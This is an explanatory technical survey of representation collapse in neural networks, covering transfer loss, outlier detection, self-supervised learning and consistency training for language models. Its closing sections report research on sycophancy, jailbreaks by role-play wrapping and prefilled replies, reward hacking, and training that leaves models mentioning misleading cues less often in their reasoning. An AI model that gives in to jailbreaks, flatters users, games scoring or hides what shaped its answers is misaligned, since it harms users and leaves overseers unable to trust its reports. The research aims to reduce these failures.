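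Beckmann and colleagues found a milder form of this grouping in the Manhattan model. Intersections with the same legal moves tended to have vectors in similar directions, although the network still distinguished nearly all of them. As a smaller model trained, its vectors reflected which moves were legal before they reliably separated individual intersections. The grouping also makes some errors harmless. If the network briefly confuses two intersections with the same legal moves, its next move is still legal, and its record of recent positions can correct the error before the two intersections require different directions.

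## When merged inputs must later be told apart

Merging 1100 and 1111 does a parity network no harm until a later task, such as testing divisibility by four, requires distinguishing them. Researchers often reuse networks by fitting a new output layer to vectors learned for another task. How much the earlier merging hurts performance on the new task depends on how complete it was and which distinctions the task requires.

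### Ten classes on two points

Hui and colleagues work out how much accuracy this can lose in an extreme case. Suppose a network learns to sort photographs of ten equally common kinds into two groups of five, animals and objects, and maps all the photographs in each group to a single point. Someone then freezes the network and fits a classifier to its vectors to tell all ten kinds apart. The classifier gives the same answer for every photograph at a given point, so it can be right about only one of the five kinds there. Its accuracy can't exceed 20 per cent, however many labelled examples it has.

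The same argument gives a ceiling of $k/C$ for $C$ equally common classes on $k$ points. With five points and ten classes, the ceiling is 50 per cent.

The argument doesn't require the photographs to land on the right points, only on one of the two. But Hui and colleagues' own measurements show that new images don't land exactly on a few points, so the ceiling doesn't bind real networks. They therefore tested whether partial merging does similar damage:

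| | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Three hidden layers of 1,024 units | ResNet-18 |
| First task | Odd or even | Animal or vehicle, four kinds of each |
| Training images, first task | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Second task | Ten digits | Eight kinds |
| Training images, second task | 500 | 10,000 |
| Test images, second task | 100 | 2,000 |

They saved each network at several stages of the first task, then retrained all the layers of each saved version on the second. On both datasets, the versions whose training images had merged more tightly did worse on the second task.

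This fits the argument, but the more tightly merged versions had generally also trained for longer, which changes other things about a network. The digit result is also noisy, because with 100 test images and an accuracy of around 90 per cent, sampling error alone is about three percentage points.

Retraining all the layers probably hid some of the damage, because the network could recover lost distinctions from its earlier layers. Hui and colleagues also tried fitting a classifier to the frozen vectors, but left out the results because accuracy was much lower.

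### What remains after apparent collapse

A network can appear to merge its inputs and still keep nearly everything that a later task needs. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the ten classes paired under five labels, so that airplanes and dogs, for instance, shared a label. The last-layer vectors formed five tight clusters, as neural collapse predicts. Within their shared cluster, however, airplanes were still closer to other airplanes than to dogs.

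Yang and colleagues then tried to recover the ten classes from these vectors alone. They drew each cluster in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together, and used a clustering algorithm to split each drawing into two groups. They fitted a linear classifier to the original vectors, using the resulting ten groups as labels. It classified more than 93 per cent of test images correctly, about as many as the same kind of network trained on all ten labels.

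The score is for the best of all possible assignments of groups to classes. Choosing the best assignment raises the score very little, since random splits would still have scored close to 50 per cent. Exact merging at five points would have made any higher score impossible.

A small example shows how so much information can survive. Suppose a network maps airplanes to (3, 0.01) and dogs, which share their label, to (3, −0.01), while images with another label lie near (−3, 0). The gap between airplanes and dogs is 300 times smaller than the gap between labels, and would be negligible by most measures of collapse. But an output layer that multiplies the second coordinate by 100 turns it into 1 for airplanes and −1 for dogs. If the gap were exactly zero, no weight could separate them.

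Small differences are still harder to use than large ones. When gradient descent fits a linear output by squared error, it learns from each direction at a rate proportional to the squared size of the variation along it. In the example, learning from the second coordinate is 90,000 times slower than learning from the first. A penalty on large weights would discourage the factor of 100, and rounding to one decimal place would erase the difference. So training on a later task may fail to use information that the vectors contain.

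Airplanes and dogs look nothing alike, so Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with more similar classes, using the 20 official groups of five related classes in CIFAR-100. Buses, pickup trucks and trains remained visibly separate, but bicycles mixed with motorcycles, and crabs with lobsters. Classes within a group separated much better when the groups were random.

This weakens their reply to Hui and colleagues, because later tasks often require distinctions within a natural category. It may also help explain why frozen vectors worked so well for Yang and colleagues and so badly for Hui and colleagues, who had grouped their photographs into animals and vehicles. Yang and colleagues found the surviving structure in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and its strength varied with the learning rate and weight decay.

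The structure was still there after 1,000 passes through the data, so it does not seem to be a sign of unfinished training. Early in training, the network with five labels formed ten clusters, one for each real class, and the clusters that shared a label drew together only later. The same ten clusters also appeared first when Yang and colleagues split each class at random and trained with 20 labels. Similarity between images seems to shape the vectors before the labels do. If so, stopping training early would preserve more distinctions.

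Yang and colleagues also prove that this kind of structure can form. Their theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer, trained on four clusters of inputs, two for each label. After training, the hidden vectors of inputs from the same cluster are much closer together than those of inputs that share only a label. The theorem requires far more input dimensions than examples. It describes the network after a specified amount of training, so it doesn't show that the structure lasts indefinitely.

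### Unfamiliar inputs on familiar points

Some later inputs belong to none of the classes a network knows. A classifier for cats and lorries will label a photograph of a mushroom as one or the other unless something flags it as unfamiliar. An outlier detector does this by computing a score $S(x)$ and flagging any input that scores below a threshold. If the score depends only on the hidden vector, and a mushroom $m$ has the same vector as a cat $c$, then

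$$h(m) = h(c) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad S(m) = S(c).$$

The detector must either flag both or accept both, whatever the score and threshold.

Merging images of the same class, such as cats with other cats, by contrast, forms tight clusters with more empty space between them, and an unfamiliar image that lands there is easy to flag. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, studied both this benefit and the worse performance on later tasks. They trained networks on 100 classes from ImageNet and tested them on eight other image datasets.

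Each network had two parts. An encoder processed the image, and an added penalty discouraged its vectors from bunching together. A "projector", made of two layers with frozen weights chosen to encourage collapse, then processed the encoder's output. For detection, Harun and colleagues used a score based on

$$\log \sum_k \exp(f_k(x)),$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the network's output for class $k$. They set the threshold so that the detector accepted 95 per cent of familiar images, then counted how many unfamiliar ones it also accepted. To measure transfer, they trained a new classifier on the vectors to recognise the classes in each of the other datasets. In the table, a smaller spread means stronger collapse:

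| Network | Layer | Spread within classes | Unfamiliar images accepted | Errors on new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Encoder | 2.18 | 88% | 42% |
| VGG17 | Projector | 0.39 | 65% | 66% |
| ResNet-18 | Encoder | 1.76 | 86% | 48% |
| ResNet-18 | Projector | 0.34 | 70% | 63% |
| ViT-Tiny | Encoder | 5.77 | 91% | 53% |
| ViT-Tiny | Projector | 2.75 | 83% | 64% |

In all three networks, the more collapsed layer was better for detection and worse for transfer. But the projector also comes later in the network, so its position may explain part of the difference.

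Comparisons between projectors give mixed evidence on whether tighter clusters help a network detect unfamiliar images. In VGG17, replacing a trainable projector with a frozen one reduced the spread from 0.50 to 0.39 and the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 74 to 65 per cent. A projector with one layer instead of two had a slightly smaller spread, 0.38, but the network accepted 87 per cent of unfamiliar images, so detection must depend on more than tight clusters.

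The experiments show that a network can merge inputs in one part and keep them apart in another. An ordinary VGG17 accepted 95 per cent of unfamiliar images as familiar and had a 50 per cent error rate on new classes. Using the projector for detection and the encoder for transfer reduced these figures to 65 and 42 per cent, while the error rate on familiar classes rose only from 12.2 to 12.6 per cent. In ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, detection improved but transfer hardly changed, and even the best of these detectors missed nearly two thirds of unfamiliar images.

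### Constraints that preserve distances

Tight clusters make outliers easier to spot only if the outliers don't land on the clusters. Van Amersfoort and colleagues, and Mukhoti and colleagues, have proposed preventing this by limiting how much a network can distort distances. In its strictest form, such a constraint requires, for any inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$c\,\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x)-h(x')\| \;\le\; C\,\|x-x'\| ,$$

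with $c$ and $C$ positive. The left-hand inequality rules out exact merging. It also guarantees a minimum distance, which the injectivity theorem for language models does not.

A layer that adds its input to its output can satisfy the constraint. Let $h(x) = x + g(x)$, and suppose that $g$ multiplies every distance by at most $L$, with $L$ below 1. The triangle inequality then gives

$$(1-L)\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x)-h(x')\| \;\le\; (1+L)\|x-x'\| .$$

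If $L$ is 0.5, one layer can at most halve a distance. Ten such layers could shrink it to about a thousandth of its original size, so the guarantee becomes weak in a deep network unless $L$ is small.

The constraint has drawbacks. A linear layer with fewer outputs than inputs always maps some different inputs to the same output, so a network that satisfies the left-hand inequality everywhere can't reduce the number of dimensions. It also has to keep two photographs of the same cat apart if their backgrounds differ, even when the background won't matter for any task. The right-hand inequality limits how far the network can separate two images that look alike but require different answers.

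Pixel-by-pixel distance between images is also a poor guide to whether an image is unfamiliar. A photograph of a mushroom on a lawn may be closer by this measure to a photograph of a cat on the same lawn than two photographs of cats are to each other. The constraint makes the network keep some difference between the mushroom and the cat, but that difference may still be too small for the detector to flag the mushroom as unfamiliar.

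Harun and colleagues note that most existing detectors leave training unchanged and only add a score afterwards. This avoids the drawbacks of constraining the network, but it cannot restore a distinction that the network has completely lost in the layers used to compute the score.

### When the object changes but its vector does not

A network can also map an input to a familiar representation after someone changes the object in the input. The network then keeps its answer even though the right answer has changed, which Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) call excessive invariance. This is the reverse of the better-known kind of adversarial example, in which a tiny change to the input alters the network's answer but not the object.

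Suppose every ship in the training photographs is on water and every lorry is on a road. A network that detects only water classifies all the photographs correctly, and merges ships only with other ships. If someone replaces the ship in a photograph with a lorry but leaves the water, the network produces the same vector and still outputs "ship".

Ordinary test images wouldn't reveal the problem, because they come from the same source and also show ships on water and lorries on roads. Similarly, the training strings were too short to reveal the difference between 1 and 11. Exposing the fault requires testing the network on combinations that the original data lacks.

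Networks can have a great deal of such invariance. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If a linear layer maps them to 512 outputs, the image can change in at least 2,560 independent directions without affecting those outputs. Many of these changes would look like noise, but some combination of them might alter the object in the photograph.

A constraint on distances would prevent the edited photograph from having exactly the same vector as the original, but the output layer could still ignore the difference and answer "ship". A correct answer therefore requires both preserving the information and training data on which using it reduces the network's error.

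### Judging similarity and identifying an input

In these examples, merging harms later use because it removes a distinction. In *Bound by Semanticity*, Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2026) derive a related trade-off that can arise when a network can't compare vectors precisely, even if every input has its own vector.

In their model, a network stores two items and then receives a third, the probe. In the similarity task, it must choose the item closer to the probe. In the identification task, the probe is identical to one of the items, and the network must choose that one. It chooses item $x_i$ with probability

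$$\frac{g(x_i, p)}{g(x_1, p) + g(x_2, p)} ,$$

where $p$ is the probe and $g$ measures similarity. In the simplest version, $g$ is 1 for anything within a distance $\varepsilon$ and 0 for anything further away. If both items are within that distance, or neither is, the network guesses.

Let $b$ be the probability that a random item lies within $\varepsilon$ of the probe, and suppose that it is the same for every probe. In the identification task, the matching item always has similarity 1, so the network errs only if the other item is also within $\varepsilon$ and it guesses wrongly. Its accuracy is

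$$p_I = 1 - \tfrac{b}{2} .$$

In the similarity task, the network is certain to be right when exactly one item is within $\varepsilon$, which has probability $2b(1-b)$. It guesses otherwise, so its accuracy is

$$p_S = 2b(1-b) + \tfrac12\big(1 - 2b(1-b)\big) = \tfrac12 + b - b^2 .$$

| Probability $b$ | Similarity accuracy | Identification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
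| 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Treating more items as similar improves similarity judgements and worsens identification up to $b = 0.5$, beyond which both get worse. If $b$ varies from probe to probe, similarity accuracy falls further, by the variance of $b$.

Identification also becomes harder as the number of items $n$ grows. For constant $b$, the accuracy is

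$$p_I = \frac{1-(1-b)^n}{nb} ,$$

which approaches $1/(nb)$. With $b = 0.5$, it falls from 75 per cent for two items to 20 per cent for ten.

The trade-off depends heavily on the assumption of limited precision. If similarity falls exponentially with distance and the network can compute it exactly, a steep enough fall brings both accuracies close to 100 per cent. The exact figures also depend on the cut-off. Nurisso and colleagues derive a formula for items on a circle whose similarity falls steadily to zero at distance $\varepsilon$. With $b = 0.5$, it gives about 0.80 for similarity and 0.85 for identification, instead of 0.75 for both.

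In the theorem, "generalisation" means success in the similarity task, which is narrower than getting new inputs right. The theorem applies to tasks where the nearness of inputs determines the answer. A parity network doesn't need to judge which of two strings is closer to a third, so the theorem doesn't imply that it must confuse strings to get new ones right.

Nurisso and colleagues looked for the trade-off in trained networks. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on photographs of birds to identify the species and to judge which of two species was the closer evolutionary relative of a third. Giving more weight to relatedness during training improved the relatedness judgements but made identification worse. This agrees with the theory, although two competing training goals could produce the same pattern for other reasons.

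Evidence from large models is more limited. Nurisso and colleagues asked language models which of two birth years was closer to a third, and the models became less accurate as the third year moved further from both. This suggests limited precision over long distances, but the researchers say they have not yet shown the trade-off itself in large language or vision-language models.

### Losses that keep a class spread out

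People who expect finer distinctions to matter later can change the training loss to preserve differences within each class. Much of this work starts from supervised contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar vectors to images with the same label and dissimilar vectors to images with different labels. When the standard loss is at its minimum, all images in a class have the same vector.

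Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Balanced*, add a term that pushes images of the same class apart. Let $h$ be an image's vector, scaled to length 1, and $h_a$ the vector of an altered copy, such as a cropped version. The added term is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(h\cdot h_a/\tau)}{\sum_{h^+}\exp(h\cdot h^+/\tau)} ,$$

where the sum runs over other images with the same label and $\tau$ is a constant. The term falls when the image moves closer to its altered copy or further from the rest of its class. A weight $\alpha$ sets its importance relative to the standard loss. In experiments on CIFAR-10, the classes remained collapsed at low $\alpha$, spread out at intermediate values and dissolved into one another at high values.

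Chen and colleagues prove that a merged class has the worst possible error when a later task requires telling its subclasses apart. This result depends on their strict measure, which counts a prediction as an error unless the right subclass gets at least $\gamma$ times the probability of the wrong one, with $\gamma$ above 1. When two subclasses share a vector, each gets a probability of one half, so every prediction counts as an error. By the usual measure, guessing between two equally common subclasses would be right half the time.

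Their more useful theoretical point is that spread alone isn't enough. If a network can map any image to any vector, it can swap the vectors of a tabby and a Siamese cat without changing the loss. The cats would be spread out but in no useful order. A later classifier needs the spread within the class to be large compared with the spread within each subclass.

Altered copies help because the network has to respond to features that survive cropping and similar changes, and images of the same subclass tend to share those features. Removing the altered copies lowered accuracy by 35.4 percentage points. Chen and colleagues also tried adding vectors from an autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, so it must retain details that the label doesn't require.

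To measure transfer, they trained networks on broad classes, froze the networks and fitted a linear classifier for the finer classes. The first row of the table shows the highest accuracy possible with exact merging if the finer classes were equally common; the other rows show measured accuracies.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2 to 10 classes | CIFAR-100, 20 to 100 | Digits, 2 to 10 | TinyImageNet, 67 to 200 |
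|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling under exact merging | 20% | 20% | 20% | 33.5% |
| Standard supervised contrastive loss | 51.8% | 56.1% | 95.4% | 43.9% |
| With the spreading term | 77.1% | 58.7% | 98.5% | 45.8% |
| With the spreading term and autoencoder | 79.1% | 65.0% | 99.0% | 49.6% |
| Contrastive loss without class labels | 77.6% | 60.5% | 98.4% | 44.9% |

Even with the standard loss, accuracy was well above the ceiling for complete merging, so the loss merged inputs only approximately. The spreading term raised accuracy on all four datasets, by between 1.9 and 25.3 points. Chen and colleagues attribute the large gain on CIFAR-10 to the dataset having only two broad classes, which makes collapse easier.

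That can't be the full explanation, because the digits also had two broad classes, and the standard loss already reached 95.4 per cent on them. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that it also matters how alike the subclasses within each class look. The digits were grouped by whether they were below 5, which puts dissimilar shapes together, whereas the CIFAR-10 images were grouped into animals and vehicles. Subclasses that look alike are more likely to merge, so a loss that keeps them apart can improve more on the standard loss.

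The network in the last row, trained without any class labels, did about as well as the one trained with the spreading term, and slightly better on CIFAR-100. Much of the spreading term's improvement may therefore come from reversing a decline in performance caused by training on broad labels.

More variance within classes is not always better. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) compared networks with different amounts of it. Networks with none had the lowest accuracy when reused to classify CIFAR-100, but across several later tasks, a network with a moderate amount had the highest average performance.

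## Training methods that ask for the same representation

Chen and colleagues changed the training loss to keep images of the same class apart, but designers often want the opposite. They may know that a dog is still a dog after it moves across a photograph, or that a user's opinion doesn't change the answer to a sum, and want the network to treat the altered input like the original. They can build the equivalence into the architecture, train an image network on pairs of altered copies, or train a language model on pairs of prompts. In all three cases the designer decides which inputs are equivalent, so if the designer is wrong, the network may treat inputs alike when it shouldn't.

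### Shifting an image

Let $T$ be an operation on inputs, such as shifting an image two pixels to the right. A layer $f$ is invariant to $T$ if the altered input gets the same vector as the original. It is equivariant if a known operation $T'$ turns the original's vector into the altered input's vector:

$$f(Tx) = f(x) \;\;\text{(invariant)}, \qquad f(Tx) = T'f(x) \;\;\text{(equivariant)}.$$

Take a row of six pixels and a layer that adds each pixel to its right-hand neighbour:

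| | Pixels | Layer's output | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 1 1 0 0 0 | 1 2 1 0 0 | 2 |
| Shifted two to the right | 0 0 0 1 1 0 | 0 0 1 2 1 | 2 |

The layer is equivariant, because shifting the pixels shifts its output by the same amount. The largest entry in that output is invariant, because the shift changes its position but not its value. Image networks often contain a pooling step, which keeps only the largest entry or the average over a range of positions. If the range covers the whole image, pooling discards the position.

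The two rows are equivalent for the task of counting bright pixels. Their hidden vectors are about 3.2 apart, but an output unit that adds the five entries of each vector and halves the total gives the correct answer, 2, for both. It would be equally accurate for bright pixels anywhere except at the two ends of the row, even in positions where none appeared in training. So a network can generalise across a symmetry by having weights that respect it, without representing equivalent inputs identically.

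Convolutional layers are equivariant to shifts because they use the same weights at every position. In *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, Mitchell and Bowers (2021) tested the effect of this by training a fully connected network and a convolutional one to copy five-digit binary numbers. They trained on the 16 even numbers, which all end in 0, and tested on the 16 odd ones. Both networks had a single layer and learned the training set perfectly. Over 100 random starts, the fully connected network copied 12 per cent of the odd numbers correctly and the convolutional one copied all of them.

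In the fully connected network, each weight links one input digit to one output digit, and its gradient is proportional to the input digit. The last digit was 0 in every training example, so the weights attached to it kept their random starting values. The convolutional network uses the same weights at every position, so after learning to copy a 1 at the other positions, it could also copy a 1 at the end.

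The inputs in this task are not equivalent, since each number needs a different output, and the network has no hidden layer in which to merge them. It succeeds entirely because it applies the same operation at every position. Mitchell and Bowers also apply convolution to a task with equivalent inputs, in which a network must learn to tell word patterns such as "ga ti ga" from those such as "ga ti ti" and then do the same with new words. There the network shares weights across words instead of positions.

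### Two altered copies of one photograph

Some equivalences are hard to write into an architecture. No simple operation on vectors corresponds to cropping a photograph, blurring it or changing its lighting. In two-view self-supervised learning, a program makes two randomly altered copies of each photograph, and training pulls their vectors together. In the simplest version the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{average of } \|f(x_1) - f(x_2)\|^2 ,$$

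where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two copies of the same photograph. Nobody has to label anything. But the loss is zero if the network sends every photograph in the world to the same point, because nothing in it requires different photographs to have different vectors.

Training won't necessarily find such a solution, even though one exists. In *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) study when it does. Their model, like the theories of neural collapse, leaves out the network, so training adjusts the vectors directly. Each example has a vector $u$, each class label has a learned vector $v$, and training pulls the vectors of each example and its label towards each other. If each "label" is a photograph and its examples are altered copies, this becomes a two-view problem.

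When every example belongs to exactly one label, nothing collapses. Each group of examples settles with its label at the average of their starting vectors, and different groups have different averages. Collapse comes from ambiguous examples. Suppose that a fraction $r$ of the examples paired with each label are paired with all the other labels too. In the two-view setting, a crop that shows nothing but blue sky would come close to this, since it could have come from many photographs. An ambiguous example settles at the mean of all the labels, $\bar v$, and each label settles at the average of its examples, so

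$$v_i = (1-r)\,v_i + r\,\bar v , \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad v_i = \bar v .$$

For any nonzero $r$, all the labels end at the same point, though they take longer to get there when $r$ is small. With many examples per label, the labels approach one another at about $r$ times the rate at which clear examples fit their labels, so if 1 per cent of examples are ambiguous, collapse takes about a hundred times as long as fitting.

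Yao and colleagues saw the same two stages when they trained real networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 with learned label vectors. Training accuracy rose quickly and then declined, while the loss kept falling. In the late stage, the loss and the distance between the two closest labels fell together.

### Why stop-gradient prevents collapse

Two methods, BYOL and SimSiam, avoid collapse without any term that pushes different photographs apart. They add a small network that tries to predict one copy's vector from the other's. They also use stop-gradient, which means that each update moves the prediction towards the target vector but treats the target as fixed.

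In the minimal model the projection head is a matrix $W$, and the loss for an example and its label is

$$\tfrac12\|Wu - v\|^2 + \tfrac12\|Wv - u\|^2 .$$

One dimension is enough to see what happens. Let $W$ be a number $w$, and let the labels average zero, so that ambiguous examples sit at zero. Without stop-gradient, both terms pull on both vectors. Setting the pull on a clear example and on its label to zero gives

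$$u = \frac{2w}{1+w^2}\,v, \qquad v = \frac{2w}{1+w^2}\,(1-r)\,u .$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $v = (1-r)\big(2w/(1+w^2)\big)^2 v$. Since $2w$ is never larger than $1+w^2$, the factor multiplying $v$ is below 1 whenever some examples are ambiguous, so $v$ must be zero. The projection head alone therefore doesn't help.

With stop-gradient, $u$ responds only to the first term and $v$ only to the second:

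$$wu = v, \qquad wv = (1-r)\,u .$$

These equations hold for a label at any distance from zero, provided that $w^2 = 1-r$. Suppose 19 per cent of the examples are ambiguous, so $w = 0.9$. The two labels can then sit at 1 and −1, with their clear examples at 1.11 and −1.11 and the ambiguous ones at 0. Given the label at 1, the head predicts 0.9, which is exactly the average of that label's examples. The ambiguous examples still shift the average, but $w$ accounts for the shift, so the labels stay where they are.

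Yao and colleagues find that, with more dimensions, the label vectors merge along some directions and can stay apart along those where $W^2$ equals $1-r$. In their simulations, stop-gradient usually kept all the labels apart, whereas the head alone led to complete collapse. On the handwritten digits, stop-gradient also kept accuracy high for the 200 passes they ran. They warn that random fluctuations in training can still occasionally cause a collapse. Their model also leaves out weight decay and momentum, either of which could change the long-run outcome.

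Other methods directly discourage the network from giving every photograph the same vector. A variance term penalises the network when the standard deviation of a coordinate across a batch of photographs falls below a threshold such as 1. The penalty is largest when all photographs share a vector, because every standard deviation is then zero. A network could still satisfy this term by computing one number for each photograph and copying it into every coordinate, so designers usually add a covariance term that discourages coordinates from varying together. Contrastive methods instead push the vectors of different photographs apart.

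An entropy term works in a similar way, because entropy is low when vectors bunch together. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, use one for networks that predict the next representation $z_t$ from the previous one and an action $a$. They minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\big] - \lambda H(z_t),$$

where $H$ is the entropy. Halving every vector in $d$ dimensions makes the next one easier to pin down and lowers the first term by $d\log 2$, but it raises the second by $\lambda d \log 2$. If $\lambda$ were below 1, shrinking everything towards a point would always pay. Their theorems assume that $\lambda$ is at least 1.

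### When colour matters

Preventing collapse to one point doesn't ensure that the network keeps the right distinctions. Red campion and white campion are wild flowers that look much alike apart from petal colour. The alterations often include random changes of colour, which may turn a copy of a white campion pink. If training succeeds, the white flower and its pink copy have the same vector, and so does a photograph of a red campion that looks just like the pink copy. A classifier given only these vectors can't tell the species apart.

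The variance and covariance terms would not stop the network from discarding colour, because it can spread its representations of the photographs over many dimensions using shape, size and background alone. Stop-gradient would not help either, since it only keeps the network from giving every photograph the same representation. Leaving colour changes out of the alterations would help, but then the network might identify cars by their paint.

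Equivariance is a compromise in which the predictor can receive a description of the alteration, such as "redder by this much", and predict how the vector should change. This requires vectors that contain information about colour. The networks that Liu and colleagues study work this way, with actions instead of alterations. Another option is to use the vectors from before the projection head. The loss compares copies only after the head, so the earlier vectors may retain some information about colour.

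### Plain prompts and prompts with irrelevant additions

Language models often change their answers for bad reasons. They may agree with a user's mistaken opinion (sycophancy), or answer a harmful request, which they would normally refuse, because the user has wrapped it in a story or role-play (a jailbreak). Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, treat both as failures to recognise equivalent prompts. They pair a plain prompt $x$, such as a multiple-choice question, with a wrapped prompt $x'$, in which the user first says they like one of the wrong answers. The model then learns to handle $x'$ as it already handles $x$.

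They compare two ways of asking for this. Output matching, which Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier, samples a response $y$ to the plain prompt from the model before training, then trains the model to give $y$ to the wrapped prompt. Activation matching compares hidden vectors. With $\theta_0$ for the weights before training, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x'), \qquad y \sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\,\cdot \mid x),$$

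$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{activation}} = \text{average over } \ell, t \text{ of } \big\|h_{\theta,\ell,t}(x') - h_{\theta_0,\ell,t}(x)\big\|^2 ,$$

where $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability of a response, $\ell$ runs over the layers and $t$ over the words that both prompts share at the end. Training on all positions was unstable. The targets come from the untrained model and stay fixed, so sending every prompt to one point would raise the activation loss instead of removing it.

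Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested whether making the activations identical would help a model avoid the user's wrong answer. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, they replaced the activations on the wrapped prompt with those from the plain one, at every layer and position. The share of questions on which the model avoided the wrong answer rose from 49 to 86 per cent. Replacing the activations at a single middle layer raised it only to 65 per cent.

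They then trained four Gemma models and the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each cell below gives the percentage before training, after activation matching and after output matching:

| Model | Avoided the user's wrong answer | Answered harmful requests in jailbreaks | Answered harmless requests that look harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49 / 64 / 62 | 54 / 17 / 2 | 95 / 93 / 92 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70 / 82 / 80 | 71 / 14 / 4 | 93 / 95 / 91 |
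| Gemma 3 4B | 62 / 73 / 74 | 89 / 72 / 34 | 98 / 100 / 92 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68 / 80 / 80 | 76 / 56 / 11 | 97 / 100 / 89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86 / 87 / 89 | 68 / 52 / 3 | 98 / 95 / 73 |

The two methods did about equally well on sycophancy, except that activation matching barely changed Gemini. Output matching was far more effective on jailbreaks, but it also made the models refuse more harmless requests. The last column comes from only about 105 requests per model, so most of its differences are within sampling error, though Gemini's fall to 73 per cent is not. Some other training settings for output matching gave Gemini a smaller gain in safety but also fewer needless refusals.

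Activation matching may have reduced jailbreaks less because it compares activations only over the final words that the two prompts share. When a user adds text at the end of a request, the prompts share few final words, so the loss covers few positions. It also doesn't cover the added text itself, which the model can still attend to while it writes the response.

Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy using output matching and activation matching, and tracked both losses under each method. Output matching moved the activations for plain and wrapped prompts further apart, yet the model became better at ignoring the user's opinion. Activation matching brought the activations closer together and improved behaviour by a similar amount, but hardly reduced the output loss. These results come from one model, and the raw distance between vectors can also grow because the vectors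 get longer. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model must represent two prompts identically to treat them alike.

### Later results with other models

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, repeated the comparison on five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and added two internal targets, the activations inside each layer's feed-forward block and the attention patterns. On a measure of sycophancy where the untrained model scores 1, matching attention reduced the score to 0.019 and matching the feed-forward activations reduced it to 0.19, both much lower than with output matching. On jailbreaks, attention matching improved the models most, although its lead over ordinary activation matching was within the margin of error.

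That doesn't fit the earlier experiments, where output matching had a large advantage against jailbreaks. The experiments used different models, and Gautam and colleagues report that jailbreak results varied from model to model, so the ranking of the methods probably doesn't hold in general.

Output matching did better than internal matching when the failure developed during the response. It completely removed the effect of an attack in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, such as an enthusiastic agreement to help. Internal matching had almost no difference to remove, because a model that reads from left to right computes the same vectors for the request whether or not the attacker's words follow it. In long conversations where a user kept rejecting its answers, Gemma 3 27B began to write as if distressed. Output matching nearly eliminated this behaviour, while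 all three kinds of internal matching made it worse.

### A plain prompt can have the wrong answer

Both methods train the model to copy whatever it does with the plain prompt. Irpan and colleagues point out that this could make a model consistently unsafe, and for jailbreaks they used only requests that the model refused in their plain form. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied consistency training to models that were already faulty. They had first trained the models to confirm users' answers to arithmetic problems, until the models also confirmed wrong ones.

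Activation matching increased this sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average and output matching by 10.0, although only the first result was consistent across runs. Africa and Mani explain that the models' answers to the plain prompts often contained the same fault, so training spread it. Activation matching also reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, by 55.2 points, and output matching reduced it by 48.5. Consistency can evidently help even in a faulty model, and it isn't fully clear why. In a related group of methods, training on the model's own outputs produced some of the improvement without any test of consistency.

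Output matching can also enforce too much sameness. A good response to a wrapped prompt might note that the user prefers answer A and then explain why A is wrong. The response to the plain prompt can't contain such a remark, so training penalises the remark. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that two models trained this way mentioned the misleading cue less often even when it had changed their answer. This makes the cue's influence harder to notice in their reasoning. For one of the two models, GPT OSS 20B, output matching did not reduce the influence, on average, of kinds of cue absent from training.

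Their alternative requires only that the model choose the suggested answer equally often under both prompts. Let $p'$ be the rate under the wrapped prompt and $p$ the rate under the plain one. A response to the wrapped prompt earns

$$-(p' - p)(T - p'),$$

where $T$ is 1 if the response follows the cue and 0 if it doesn't. If the model picks the suggested answer 40 per cent of the time with the cue and 5 per cent without it, following the cue earns −0.21 and ignoring it earns 0.14. The wording is free. On new kinds of cue, this reduced the influence at least as much as output matching did, and the models still mentioned the cue about as often as before or more. It needed only 64 questions, but 256 sampled responses for each.

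### What each method takes for granted

| Method | Assumption | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant layer | The operation never changes the right answer | Turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9 |
| Equivariant layer | The same rule applies after the operation | The last digit of a number needs a different rule from the others |
| Two altered copies | No later task needs what the alterations change | Telling red campion from white |
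| Output matching | The response to the plain prompt also suits the wrapped one | "I'm allergic to nuts. What should I bake?" |
| Activation matching | The shared words need the same processing in both prompts | "Here, + means multiply. What is 2 + 3?" |

The equivariant layer keeps the inputs apart but can't learn the exception, so the problem usually shows up in the training error. Under the other assumptions, the network merges inputs it should keep apart or, with output matching, gives the same wrong answers as if it had merged them, and the training loss may still be very low.

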